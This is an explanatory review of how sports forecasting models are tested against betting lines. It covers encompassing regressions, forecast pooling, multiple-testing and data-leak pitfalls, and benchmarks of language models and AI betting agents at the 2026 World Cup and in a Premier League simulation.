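Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, prove that a model less accurate than the market can still make money if its errors are sufficiently unrelated to the market's. In their example, a home team has a true chance of 50%, the bookmaker estimates 30%, and a bettor estimates 70%. Both estimates are off by 20 percentage points, but the bookmaker's odds on the home team are too generous, so the bettor gains an average of 0.5/0.3 - 1 = 67% of his stake, ignoring the vig. If he had shared the bookmaker's estimate, he would have had no reason to bet. This is difficult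 to achieve in practice because models and bookmakers mostly use the same information, so their errors tend to be similar.

A regression measures how much the model adds:

actual margin = *a* + *b* × line + *c* × (model - line) + error,

where "line" is the margin the spread predicts. If *c* is 0, the researcher should ignore the model when he has the line. If *c* is 1 (with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1), he should ignore the line. A value in between is the weight the model deserves in an average of the two. In the examples above, *c* is 0.31 for the model with unrelated errors and 0 for the one that copies the spread. The same regression works for totals.

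For the model with unrelated errors, one NFL season gives the estimate of *c* a standard error of about 0.22, so a true value of 0.31 would often be indistinguishable from zero. A researcher needs about 1,100 games for an 80% chance of detecting it. None of these can be games used to fit the model, because a model looks more informative than it is on those games.

Economists call this a test of forecast encompassing. One forecast encompasses another if the second adds no information to it. Reade, Singleton and Brown (2020) argue that such regressions are the best way to compare point forecasts with probability forecasts, which don't share a natural scale. In their study of English Premier League scores, each type generally added information to the other.

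### Pooling two probability forecasts

For probabilities, the equivalent is a logarithmic pool. It combines the market's probability *m* and the model's probability *s* for each outcome:

pooled probability ∝ *m*^(1 - *w*) × *s*^*w*,

where ∝ means that the researcher rescales the results to add up to one. When there are only two outcomes, this is a weighted average of the log-odds. If the market gives the home team 60%, the model gives it 70%, and *w* is 0.3, the log-odds are 0.7 × 0.405 + 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.538, which is a probability of 63%.

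The researcher chooses the model's weight, *w*, to get the best log score on one set of games, then checks on later games whether the pooled forecast beats the market alone. A weight of zero means the model adds nothing to the market's forecast.

The method comes from horse racing. *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 2008) describes how to combine a model's probabilities with those implied by the public's betting. This version gives the market and the model separate powers that don't have to add up to one. A power above one on the market can correct a favourite–longshot bias by itself, so the model doesn't get credit for that correction. In a pool with only *w*, the model might get a positive weight just for being more confident about favourites.

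### A full test on Italian soccer

Pitcan applied both kinds of test to Italy's top soccer league, Serie A, using 7,220 matches from 2007–08 to 2025–26. The model estimates an attack rating and a defence rating for each club, converts them into a scoring rate for each team in a match, and applies the Dixon–Coles correction to low scores. A match's weight in the estimates halves every 347 days.

The design avoids most of the ways in which a model can get undeserved credit. Pitcan refitted the model every two weeks using only earlier matches, chose all the settings on the six seasons from 2013–14 to 2018–19, and then scored the next seven seasons once. The benchmark was mainly Pinnacle's closing odds, with the vig removed by Shin's method. The test covered 2,660 matches:

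| Forecast | Ranked probability score | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.1905 | 0.9620 | 54.8% |
| Model fitted to goals | 0.1972 | 0.9858 | 53.4% |
| Model fitted to shots on target | 0.2001 | 0.9959 | 52.9% |
| Past frequency of each result | 0.2318 | 1.0846 | 40.6% |

The goals model is competent, since it closed 84% of the gap in ranked probability score between forecasts from past frequencies and the market. It was still clearly worse than the market, by 0.0067 (95% interval 0.0046 to 0.0088, from a paired bootstrap), and the market was ahead in all seven seasons.

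The pairing mattered here too. Taken separately, the market's score has an interval of 0.1856 to 0.1957, and the model's has an interval of 0.1921 to 0.2024. Because these overlap, a reader who saw only them might have concluded that the test was too small to separate the two.

Accuracy alone would have been much weaker evidence. If exactly one of the two forecasts was right in a tenth of the matches, the 1.4-point gap in accuracy would be about 2.3 standard errors, compared with more than six for the gap in ranked probability score.

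The goals model got a weight of 0.000 when pooled with the market. The weight couldn't go below zero, so this might have meant only that the fitting procedure had stopped at the limit. Pitcan therefore calculated the log loss for every weight from 0 to 1. The loss rose steadily with the model's weight in both the fitting seasons and the test seasons.

Goals are rare, so the ratings might have been too noisy to reveal the model's information. To check this, Pitcan fitted the same kind of model to shots on target, which are more frequent. In a pool of the two models, the shots model got a weight of 0.35, so each model had information the other lacked. In a pool with the market, the shots model got zero weight, as the goals model had. The closing price already included the information from both.

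When Pitcan allowed negative weights, the best weight was -0.225. A negative weight on a cautious model makes the pooled forecast more confident than the market, so it probably corrects for a slightly cautious market. It improved the log loss on the test seasons by only 0.0006, which could be chance.

The calibration results support the same conclusion. Pitcan measured calibration by regressing home wins on the forecast log-odds, where a slope of 1 means the probabilities are neither too cautious nor too confident. The goals model had a slope of 0.995 and the market had one of 1.103, so the market was a little too cautious. The market still scored better because its forecasts were sharper, which gave them better resolution. A model like this can therefore be useful for simulating a whole season, which requires well-calibrated probabilities.

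A weight of zero doesn't prove that the model adds nothing. A rough calculation from the published log losses gives the weight a standard error of about 0.1, so the test would have detected a true weight of 0.3 but could have missed one of 0.05. Part of the model's deficit arises because the closing odds include late team news, while the model has no information about players. A model with data on player injuries or training might do better. The result also covers only one league.

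Models have added information to the odds in other markets. A study of two English Premier League seasons, described by the University of Reading, used encompassing regressions and found that a standard model's probabilities for exact scores were better than those implied by the odds. The odds for exact scores had a favourite–longshot bias, which left room for the model to improve on them. The odds for match results generally did not have this bias.

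*Comparing the Effectiveness of One- and Two-Step Conditional Logit Models* (Sung and Johnson, 2007) fitted a model to horse races at one British track using ten facts about each horse, such as its past speed, starting position and jockey. It then estimated the two powers in Benter's formula on 555 later races. The estimates were about 0.78 for the market and 0.14 for the model, each with a standard error of about 0.045, so the model's contribution was small but about three standard errors from zero.

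### Records against the spread

A model's record against the spread is the share of games in which it picked the team that covered. A model that has no information beyond the spread will be right about half the time, so the record directly measures added information. It is in effect a crude version of the regression on (model - line) that keeps only the direction of each difference.

Counting how often a model picks the right side of the spread is a much less sensitive test than the regression. The model with unrelated errors, which had a higher RMSE than the spread, would pick the right side 52.6% of the time, just above the break-even rate of 52.4%. A researcher would need about 2,800 games for an 80% chance of distinguishing that record from 50%, two and a half times as many as the regression needs.

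A record against the spread also can't replace a measure of score error, because a model can have a good record and still forecast scores very badly. Dmochowski proves that the best estimator for picking sides doesn't have to be close to the true median margin, as long as it is on the same side of the spread as the median. If the Lakers are at -4.5 and their true median margin is 6, a model that predicts a 25-point win makes the same correct pick as one that predicts 6.

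For judging a forecast, the right null hypothesis is 50%, and the test is

*z* = (share of correct picks - 0.5) × 2√*n*,

where *n* is the number of games without pushes. For judging whether the forecast could make money, the null hypothesis is 52.4%, which is much harder to reject. A record of 54% is 1.96 standard errors above 50% after 600 games. It is that far above 52.4% only after about 3,700, roughly 13 full NFL seasons with a bet on every game. Even then, a model whose true rate is 54% has only an even chance of passing the test.

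### Rules that win by chance

These calculations assume that the researcher tested one model. If he tests 20 unrelated rules with no skill, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% level. Over one NFL season, the best of the 20 would typically be right in almost 56% of games.

Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert (2022), in *Efficient Spread Betting Markets*, show how much this has affected published research. They collected 628 tests of simple betting rules against the spread, such as always backing the home team or backing teams after a week off. More than half would have made money in the games used to test them. By the usual standard for a single test, 18% had records significantly different from 50%, and 7% were significantly profitable.

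The Bonferroni adjustment, the usual correction for many tests, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 628 tests, that requires a *z* of 3.95. This threshold is too strict because many of the rules are near copies of each other. Vandenbruaene and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with 85 rules that are less alike, got thresholds a little above 3, and recommend requiring a *z* of at least 3. At that threshold, only 3% of the 628 rules differ significantly from 50%, and none is significantly profitable.

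That 3% is still about ten times what chance would produce, so some biases were probably real, although researchers are more likely to publish rules that worked. The most consistent bias favoured underdogs, who covered the spread more than half the time in 20 of 22 studies. It was too small to be profitable, but it is another reason to check how often a model picks underdogs.

The best records came from the smallest samples. Visiting favourites in the NFL covered in 30 of 41 games (73%) after a week off. Home underdogs in the NFL playoffs covered in 14 of 19 games from 1976 to 1996, but in only 7 of 17 over the next three seasons.

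Testing each season separately can also turn up biases that are only chance. Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues (2024), in *Are Betting Markets Inefficient?*, simulated soccer betting markets whose odds were exactly right and found that significant biases would still probably appear in single seasons. In 14 seasons of real data, they found biases in some seasons, but none that persisted or appeared across leagues.

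### Design faults that make a model look better

**Odds as model inputs.** A model that uses a match's betting odds as an input starts from the market's forecast, so its accuracy will be close to the market's. This can be mistaken for an achievement, as it was in a 2018 study by Pitcan. The study's models used bookmakers' odds and reached 53.0% accuracy, which it compared favourably with the market's 55.3%, even though the models were less accurate than the odds they had been given.

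The fault usually shows when removing the odds lowers the model's accuracy, or when its forecasts hardly differ from the line. Odds are a legitimate input if the aim is to improve on the market, but the model then has to beat the market clearly. Among the tennis models compared in *Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis*, the only one ahead of the bookmakers used their odds as an input. It led by 0.10 percentage points, or four of the 3,996 matches.

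Information from after the forecast date can get into a model in many ways. A season average may include the game the model is predicting, or a team rating may come from the end of the season. A language model's training data may contain the results of any games played before the data were collected, so researchers should test it on later games and make sure it can't look up the results.

The usual sign of such a leak is a model that beats the closing line by a wide margin. Pitcan measured the effect by deliberately putting a one-line error into the code that separates past matches from future ones. The model's ranked probability score improved by 0.0123, nearly twice the amount by which it had trailed the market, so a model that was clearly worse than the closing odds appeared clearly better. The same check is useful in any study, because if a deliberate leak doesn't change the results,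 the test may already contain one. An audit of the same project found that one of its automated checks for leaks had passed a version of the code that leaked.

**Tuning on the test seasons.** If a researcher tries many settings and reports the one that did best on the test games, those games are no longer a fair test. The sign is a good record in the seasons used for tuning and an ordinary one afterwards. The remedy is to choose every setting on earlier seasons, as Pitcan did, and to report how many versions were tried. Recording forecasts before the games is better still, because it rules out both tuning on the results and leaks of later data.

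A model can also look informative because the line is old or wrong. For example, a "model" that copied Sunday's closing spread would get *c* = 1 in a regression against Tuesday's spread, even though it has no information beyond the market's. A simple check is to repeat the comparison with the closing line and with a second source of lines. If the model's advantage appears with only one source, that source's lines are probably old or wrong.

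An earlier study of tennis betting used Wikipedia page views to find players whose chances bookmakers underestimated, and reported returns of 17% and 29% for two versions of its model. *Not feeling the buzz* (Clegg and Cartlidge, 2023) reproduced these returns and traced them to one bet on Polona Hercog to beat Misaki Doi in 2019. The data file listed Bet365's price as 5.50, although the average price was 1.85 and the best price at any bookmaker was 2.10. Because the stakes grew with the apparent error in the price, the simulated bettor put 39% of his money on Hercog, who won. Without that bet, the two versions lost 7% and 6%.

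Even apart from the wrong price, page views predicted the errors in the bookmakers' average odds from 2015 to 2018, with a coefficient of 0.009 and a standard error of 0.004. When Clegg and Cartlidge added matches from 2020 to 2023, the coefficient for the new period was not significant, and the one strategy that had remained profitable after the correction made no further profit. Bookmakers may have started to account for the information in page views, or the original effect, at just over two standard errors, may have been luck.

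## How statistical models, human experts and AI systems have fared against the lines

### Models and experts in the NFL

For about fifty years, statistical models have come close to the betting market without staying ahead of it for long. In 1980, the statistician David Harville published a method that used past results to pick the winners of NFL games from 1971 to 1977. According to the review by Stekler and colleagues, his method was right 70% of the time and the market 72%. Over about 1,300 games, that gap is roughly two standard errors, so the market was probably better, but not by much.

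Later comparisons favour the market more clearly. Boulier and Stekler (2003) tested the *New York Times* power scores, which rate each NFL team on its winning percentage, its margins of victory and the quality of its opponents. The team with the higher score won 61% of the time, and always picking the home team would have done about as well. The newspaper's sports editor was right in 60% of games from 1994 to 2000, and the market in about 65%. Over the roughly 1,700 games in those seasons, the market's lead over the power scores is more than three standard errors, even if the two picked different winners in a fifth of the games.

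The largest study is by Song, Boulier and Stekler (2007), who collected 31,000 predictions for the 2000 and 2001 seasons. Nearly 18,000 came from 70 experts, mainly sports commentators, and the rest came from statistical systems. Both groups picked about 62% of winners, compared with 66% for the market, though the systems were more consistent with each other than the experts were. Against the spread, both groups were right about half the time, and most of the systems were below 50%.

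The 31,000 predictions cover only about 500 games, so they are weaker evidence than 31,000 independent predictions would be. When an underdog wins on a lucky field goal, dozens of forecasters are wrong at once. The gap of four percentage points amounts to about 20 games over two seasons. The market's consistency is better evidence. It picked at least 63% of the winners in every season from 1994 to 2001 and was the most accurate method in all eight.

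Some models beat the spread for a while. Models by Zuber and colleagues (1985) and Sauer and colleagues (1988) picked the right side in 59% of games in 1983, which would have been very profitable, but in only 39% in 1984. If the two seasons had similar numbers of picks, the average is 49%. The models also explained 73% to 81% of the variance in winning margins, about five times as much as the spread does, so the researchers presumably fitted them to statistics from the games themselves, such as yards gained.

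Glickman and Stern (1998) used a better method that let each team's strength change over time. For the last eight weeks of the 1993 season, its predictions were about as accurate as the betting line and would have made a profit against it. But eight weeks is only about 110 games, and someone picking sides by coin flip would beat the 52.4% break-even rate over that many games about three times in ten.

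At best, later NFL models have usually been about as accurate as the line too. The survey *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026) describes a model by David and colleagues that combines the outputs of several "committees" of smaller models. The model was about as accurate as the Las Vegas line and better than many other computer systems.

### Soccer odds-setters

In soccer, bookmakers' odds-setters are the hardest experts to beat. Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005) compared bookmakers' odds with forecasts from a complex statistical model and found virtually no difference in accuracy. Newspaper tipsters were much worse, and earlier studies found their forecasts had little value. This may be because odds-setters lose money when they are wrong and tipsters don't.

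Several studies from 1989 to 2004 found that soccer models contained information that the odds lacked. However, bookmakers in that period set their odds at the start of the week and left them unchanged until the match. Modern closing odds are a harder test. Pitcan's model of Italian soccer, for example, added no information to them.

### Public ratings and machine learning

The gap between good public ratings and the line is now very small in college football, at least for picking winners. Talisman Red's *College Football Computer Ratings* gives a record for games in the top division from 2021 to November 2024:

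| Forecast | Winners picked |
|---|---|
| Talisman Red's ratings | about 70% |
| Jeff Sagarin's ratings | about 71% |
| ESPN's Football Power Index | about 71% |
| Mid-week betting line | about 72% |

Talisman Red's simple system uses scores but not yards, turnovers or other statistics. A gap of one percentage point is seven or eight games in a season. If a rating and the line disagreed in a tenth of games, that gap is less than two standard errors over the whole period. The figures are also rounded, so Sagarin's ratings and the line may be closer than they look. However, none of the three ratings beat the benchmark, the mid-week line, which is usually a little easier to beat than the closing line.

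*NFL Outcome Predictor*, a hobby project, tested a series of increasingly complex models on NFL games from 2019 to 2024 that were not used to train them. Each step brought the share of winners picked correctly closer to the closing line's, but no model exceeded it. The machine-learning models, which used each team's efficiency per play and days of rest, were no better than a simple team rating adjusted for the quarterback. The project is a weak source, but its result is consistent with older NFL research.

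BCF Toys' *2024 Game Projections* lists a projected margin and total for each college football game alongside the final score, closing spread and closing total. The site has similar pages for every season back to 2011. Researchers could use these pages to run the paired tests on margins and totals instead of only counting winners.

In the NBA, the best version of Adams and colleagues' model picked the winner about three percentage points less often than the lines did. In baseball, *Assessing win strength in MLB win prediction models* reports positive returns on run-line bets with suitable betting strategies and large losses with naive ones. The positive returns are weak evidence that the models used information the lines didn't reflect, because the same forecasts also produced the losses, and the profitable strategy needs to be tested on later seasons.

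### Language models at the 2026 World Cup

The 2026 soccer World Cup was a clean test of large language models because they were trained before its 104 matches and could not have memorised the results. Several groups recorded the models' forecasts before each match and compared them with those of bookmakers.

*LLM-SoccerArena* has the most careful benchmark. For every match, the researchers collected the last odds before kick-off from 15 to 25 bookmakers, removed the vig from each with the proportional method, and took the median. They compared this with forecasts from seven models, made about two hours before kick-off with web search available. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors for a home win, a draw and an away win, so a forecaster who gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667.

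| Forecaster | Brier score | Winner accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.497 | 63.5% |
| Closing odds | 0.498 | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.500 | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.506 | 63.5% |
| Average of the seven models | 0.507 | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.511 | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.517 | 61.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.518 | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.529 | 60.1% |

Gemini's lead over the odds is 0.001, with a 95% interval from -0.006 to 0.008, and Gemini was singled out as the best of seven models only after the results were in. The other six trailed the odds. Mistral picked the most winners but had the second-worst Brier score, which is another reason not to rank forecasters by winner accuracy alone.

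The interval for Gemini's lead is surprisingly narrow for only 104 matches. It implies that Gemini's probabilities typically differed from the market's by only two or three percentage points. Larger differences would have made the gap between the two scores vary much more from match to match.

### Models that can read the odds

The models had web search, so they could look up the odds. Their written explanations mentioned odds or betting markets 60 percentage points more often with search than without it. A model can match the market by finding its probabilities and repeating them. Matching the odds therefore shows a useful ability to find and use good information, but not that the model could have produced the forecast without the market.

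The same models did worse without web search. Twenty-four hours before kick-off, their average Brier score was 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it. The researchers didn't separate the benefit of reading the odds from that of reading about injuries and line-ups.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026), which tests models on forecasting questions more generally, hides the market price because every model that saw it moved towards the market's forecast without reliably beating it. Comparing those models with the market therefore measured how well they copied it. Hiding the price would be harder in a sports test, since previews and news articles often quote the odds. A researcher who can't hide it can still combine the model's probabilities with the market's and check whether the model gets any weight.

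Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) ran a similar test in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, using four models through their ordinary user interfaces. The models forecast each match about 24 hours before it began. All four picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and each model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. The market had the best Brier score, 0.469, and the models' scores ranged from 0.471 to 0.483.

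On log loss, though, two of the four models, Grok (0.803) and Claude (0.806), did slightly better than the market (0.807). Gaps this small could easily be chance. The market odds for the 32 knockout matches were also opening lines, and the models could have seen newer odds before they answered.

### Three studies, three different records for the favourites

The World Cup studies report different results for the bookmakers, although they cover the same tournament. Bookmakers' favourites won 66 of the 104 matches in *LLM-SoccerArena*, 67 in *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) and 71 in the study by Ding and colleagues. The market's Brier score was 0.498 in *LLM-SoccerArena* and 0.469 in the study by Ding and colleagues. That 0.029 difference is far larger than the gap between the market and the best model in either study.

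Different odds are unlikely to explain the gap, because opening and closing odds usually give similar probabilities. More plausibly, the researchers recorded a few results differently. A knockout match won in extra time counts as a draw after 90 minutes, so a researcher who copies the final score by mistake will record a win, usually for the favourite. Changing four or five results in this way would account for the whole gap. Ding and colleagues say they used the 90-minute result, but they worked out the knockout results by hand from transcripts. The other two studies also differ slightly, with 29 draws in one and 27 in the other.

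Comparing a model with the market is still meaningful within each study, because both were scored on the same results, but comparing a model from one study with the market from another is misleading. Claude's 0.471 in one study looks much better than the closing odds' 0.498 in the other, but Claude scored worse than the odds in its own study.

### Handicaps, goals and exact scores

Wang and colleagues asked six models to fill in a card of seven bets before every match. The models picked the correct result in 63.9% of matches on average, while always picking the bookmaker's favourite would have been right in 64.4%. The models chose the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches, so the two sets of picks were mostly the same. Each model also picked too few draws, between 8 and 14.

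The models picked the right side of the handicap in 54.5% of matches on average, and the best of the six, Claude, did so in 58.7%. Always backing the favourite was right in 53.8%. Claude's result is about 1.8 standard errors above 50%, which is weak evidence of skill for the best of six models. The prompt also included the handicap, so the models started from the market's forecast.

The models did better at predicting whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals, with 56.9% right on average and 62.5% for GPT-5.5. But the line was 2.5 in every match. When a strong team plays a very weak one, the bookmakers may well think at least three goals are likely, and the over will then have the lower price. As with uneven spread prices, always picking the side with the lower price would be right more than half the time. The record would be informative only if the line had even prices in each match,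 or if the researchers compared the picks with the prices.

The models were weakest at predicting exact scores. They were right in 13.5% of matches on average, the same as a forecaster who always picked the most common score. More than a quarter of their predictions were 2–1.

*WorldCupArena* (2026), a separate benchmark with almost the same name, reports a small win for a model. Claude Opus 4.7 with search got 70.7% of results right, compared with 68.3% for the bookmaker BetVictor. Over the full tournament of 104 matches, the difference would be two or three matches. The two percentages may not come from the same matches. BetVictor's figure matches 71 correct results out of 104, but no whole number of correct results out of 104 gives 70.7%. Claude's figures for results and exact scores both fit a sample of 58 matches, with 41 results and 10 exact scores correct. If Claude's figures do come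 from 58 matches, the comparison needs BetVictor's record on the same 58.

Another claimed win over the betting market depends on how the forecasts are scored. *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (2026) used several language-model agents with different information to predict exact scores in 56 World Cup matches. Each forecaster named three likely scores, gave each a probability, and earned points for each score weighted by that probability. The agent that read the news averaged 1.066 points, and the betting market averaged 1.033.

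This measure rewards forecasters for overstating their probabilities. The language models gave their three scores a combined probability of 38% to 39% on average, and the market gave its three 36%. A forecaster who raised all three probabilities by a tenth would earn a tenth more points without knowing anything more about the match. The news agent's lead was only 3%, so its larger probabilities could account for all of it. When each forecaster had to name a single score, the market did best, with 11 of 56 exactly right.

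### Why betting returns are a poor measure of forecasts

Some studies judge models by the money they would make betting, which depends on more than their forecasts. In the study by Ding and colleagues, Grok and Claude had almost identical Brier scores (0.4706 and 0.4705), but when the models placed their own virtual bets, Grok made 10.3% on its stakes and Claude lost 18.1%. Grok nearly always backed the favourite, while Claude bet against the market's most likely result 58% of the time.

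Even Grok's profit is not evidence of skill. Staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned 10.0%, because favourites did unusually well in that data set. If some results were wrongly recorded to the favourites' benefit, these returns are also too high.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could forecast and bet in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each agent got past results, player statistics and odds, and had to build its own forecasting model and bet on every matchday. It could bet on the match result or on whether there would be more than 2.5 goals, at bookmakers' closing odds with a vig of about 5.3%. The researchers ran each AI model through the season five times.

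| Model | Average return on starting money | Log loss minus the market's, on bets placed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | -7.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | -11.2% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | -51.6% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | -66.0% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | -89.6% | +0.080 |

Every model lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. The last column comes closer to measuring forecast accuracy, and it shows that the agents were less accurate than the market. But it covers only the bets each agent chose to place. Agents bet where their forecasts differed most from the odds, which is also where their mistakes are likely to be largest, so the column probably exaggerates how far they trailed the market over all matches.

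The size of the losses depends heavily on staking. The Kelly criterion, a formula for choosing stakes, recommends betting the fraction

*f* = (*rp* - (1 - *p*))/*r*

of one's money, where *p* is the chance of winning and *r* is the profit per unit staked. If *p* is correct, this gives the fastest long-run growth. If *p* is too high, the formula recommends stakes that are too large.

Suppose an agent thinks a bet at decimal odds of 2.10 has a 55% chance of winning, and the true chance is 46%. The Kelly formula recommends staking 14% of its money. After 100 such bets, each sized to its current balance, the agent would typically have lost 79% of its money. It would have lost 17% by betting a quarter of the recommended stake, and about 4% by betting 1% each time. The forecasts are equally bad in all three cases, so the losses differ only because of the stakes.

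Kimi wrote a correct function for calculating Kelly stakes but never used it, and one of its runs ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining money on a single match. One GPT-5.4 run concluded that it couldn't beat the market and bet pennies for the rest of the season, which protected its return without improving its forecasts.

The simulation also used a past season that the models might remember. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew the score of Burnley against Manchester City, then relied on its statistical model instead. The researchers told agents to follow fixed rules rather than their memory, but could not fully enforce this. Remembering results would normally improve the models' returns, so it can't explain the losses. However, a future model that makes a profit on this season would need to be tested on new matches.

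### Newer models on general questions

Several newer studies compare language models with prediction markets on questions not specifically about sport. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) found that the leading agents were about level with the market when they could search for information, but every model was behind without search. The paper suggests that search closes the gap by giving the agents the same public information that traders used. It also cites earlier work in which language models beat a market only shortly after it opened, which is comparable to beating an opening line.

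*ForecastGym* (2026) includes GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, both newer than the models in the World Cup studies. Averaged over 574 cases, their Brier scores work out at 0.220 and 0.246, compared with 0.195 for the market. These scores are for yes-or-no questions, so they aren't comparable with the World Cup scores. Both models were about as good as the market when the evidence pointed towards what happened. When it pointed the other way, GPT-5.6 scored 0.387 and the market 0.313, so the market seems to have been better at discounting misleading evidence.

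These results don't carry over directly to sport, where the closing line reflects a long history of similar games and large amounts of betting money. If anything, that should make the line harder to beat than the market price on an unusual political question.

### Are smaller markets easier to beat?

The argument that lines are easier to beat in smaller markets is that bookmakers spend less effort on minor leagues, college games and player statistics, and accept smaller bets on them, so informed bettors have less reason to correct mistakes. Research on horse racing supports part of this argument. Stekler and colleagues cite two studies in which the favourite–longshot bias shrank as the amount bet on a race grew.

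The best-known cases of ratings that beat the market come from college basketball. Kaplan and Garstka (2001) studied the national tournament, in which organisers rank the teams in each region from 1 to 16. Picking the higher-ranked team was slightly more accurate than following the betting market, and Sagarin's ratings were more accurate than both. Harville (2003) found that his statistical method picked the most winners in the 2000 tournament. When Stekler and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no other studies in which the market did not beat both models and experts.

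The samples were small, since a tournament of 64 teams has only 63 games. If a rating and the market favor different teams in nine of them and the rating is right in six, its accuracy is almost five percentage points higher, which happens fairly often by luck.

Krieger and Fodor's results for minor college basketball conferences suggest that small markets may have fewer informed bettors but also less uninformed money to push the line away from the median outcome. In Talisman Red's comparison for college football, the betting line slightly outperformed the public ratings.

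There is stronger evidence that models can beat the bookmakers on unusual types of bet, such as exact soccer scores, where they have improved on the odds. The same may be true of bets on player statistics, which also get less attention than the main lines, but this is an extrapolation. A researcher who beats the line in such a market should report that the benchmark was weaker, and ideally test the same method on a major league too.

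### The results side by side

The table lists the main comparisons. "Winners" means the share of games or matches in which the forecast picked the right result.

| Forecaster | Games | Benchmark | Forecaster's result | Benchmark's result | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harville's model | NFL, 1971–77 | Betting market | 70% of winners | 72% | Ties count as half a correct pick |
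| *New York Times* power scores | NFL, 1994–2000 | Betting market | 61% of winners | 65% | Measures winners only |
| Experts and systems in Song, Boulier and Stekler | NFL, 2000–01 | Betting market | 62% of winners | 66% | About 500 separate games |
| Zuber's and Sauer's models | NFL, 1983 and 1984 | Point spread | 59%, then 39% of sides | 50% by chance | The good season did not repeat |
| Glickman and Stern's model | NFL, last 8 weeks of 1993 | Betting line | Similar accuracy, with a profit | – | About 110 games |
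| Statistical model in Forrest, Goddard and Simmons | English soccer | Bookmakers' odds | Virtually equal | – | Odds set days before the match |
| Sagarin's ratings, from Talisman Red | College football, 2021–24 | Mid-week line | 71% of winners | 72% | Rounded figures, no closing line |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *LLM-SoccerArena* | 104 World Cup matches | Closing odds | Brier 0.497 | 0.498 | Could read the odds, best of seven |
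| Four language models, in Ding and colleagues | 104 World Cup matches | Pre-match odds | Brier 0.471 to 0.483 | 0.469 | Could read the odds, opening lines in knockouts |
| Six language models, in Wang and colleagues | 104 World Cup matches | Bookmaker's favourite | 63.9% of winners | 64.4% | Handicap included in the prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with search, in *WorldCupArena* | World Cup matches, perhaps 58 | BetVictor's odds | 70.7% of winners | 68.3% | Short sample, perhaps different matches |
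| Five AI agents, in Grady and colleagues | Premier League, 2023–24 | Closing odds | Log loss worse by 0.016 to 0.080 | – | Covers only the bets the agents placed |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, in *ForecastGym* | 574 general cases | Market price | Brier 0.220 | 0.195 | Not specifically about sport |
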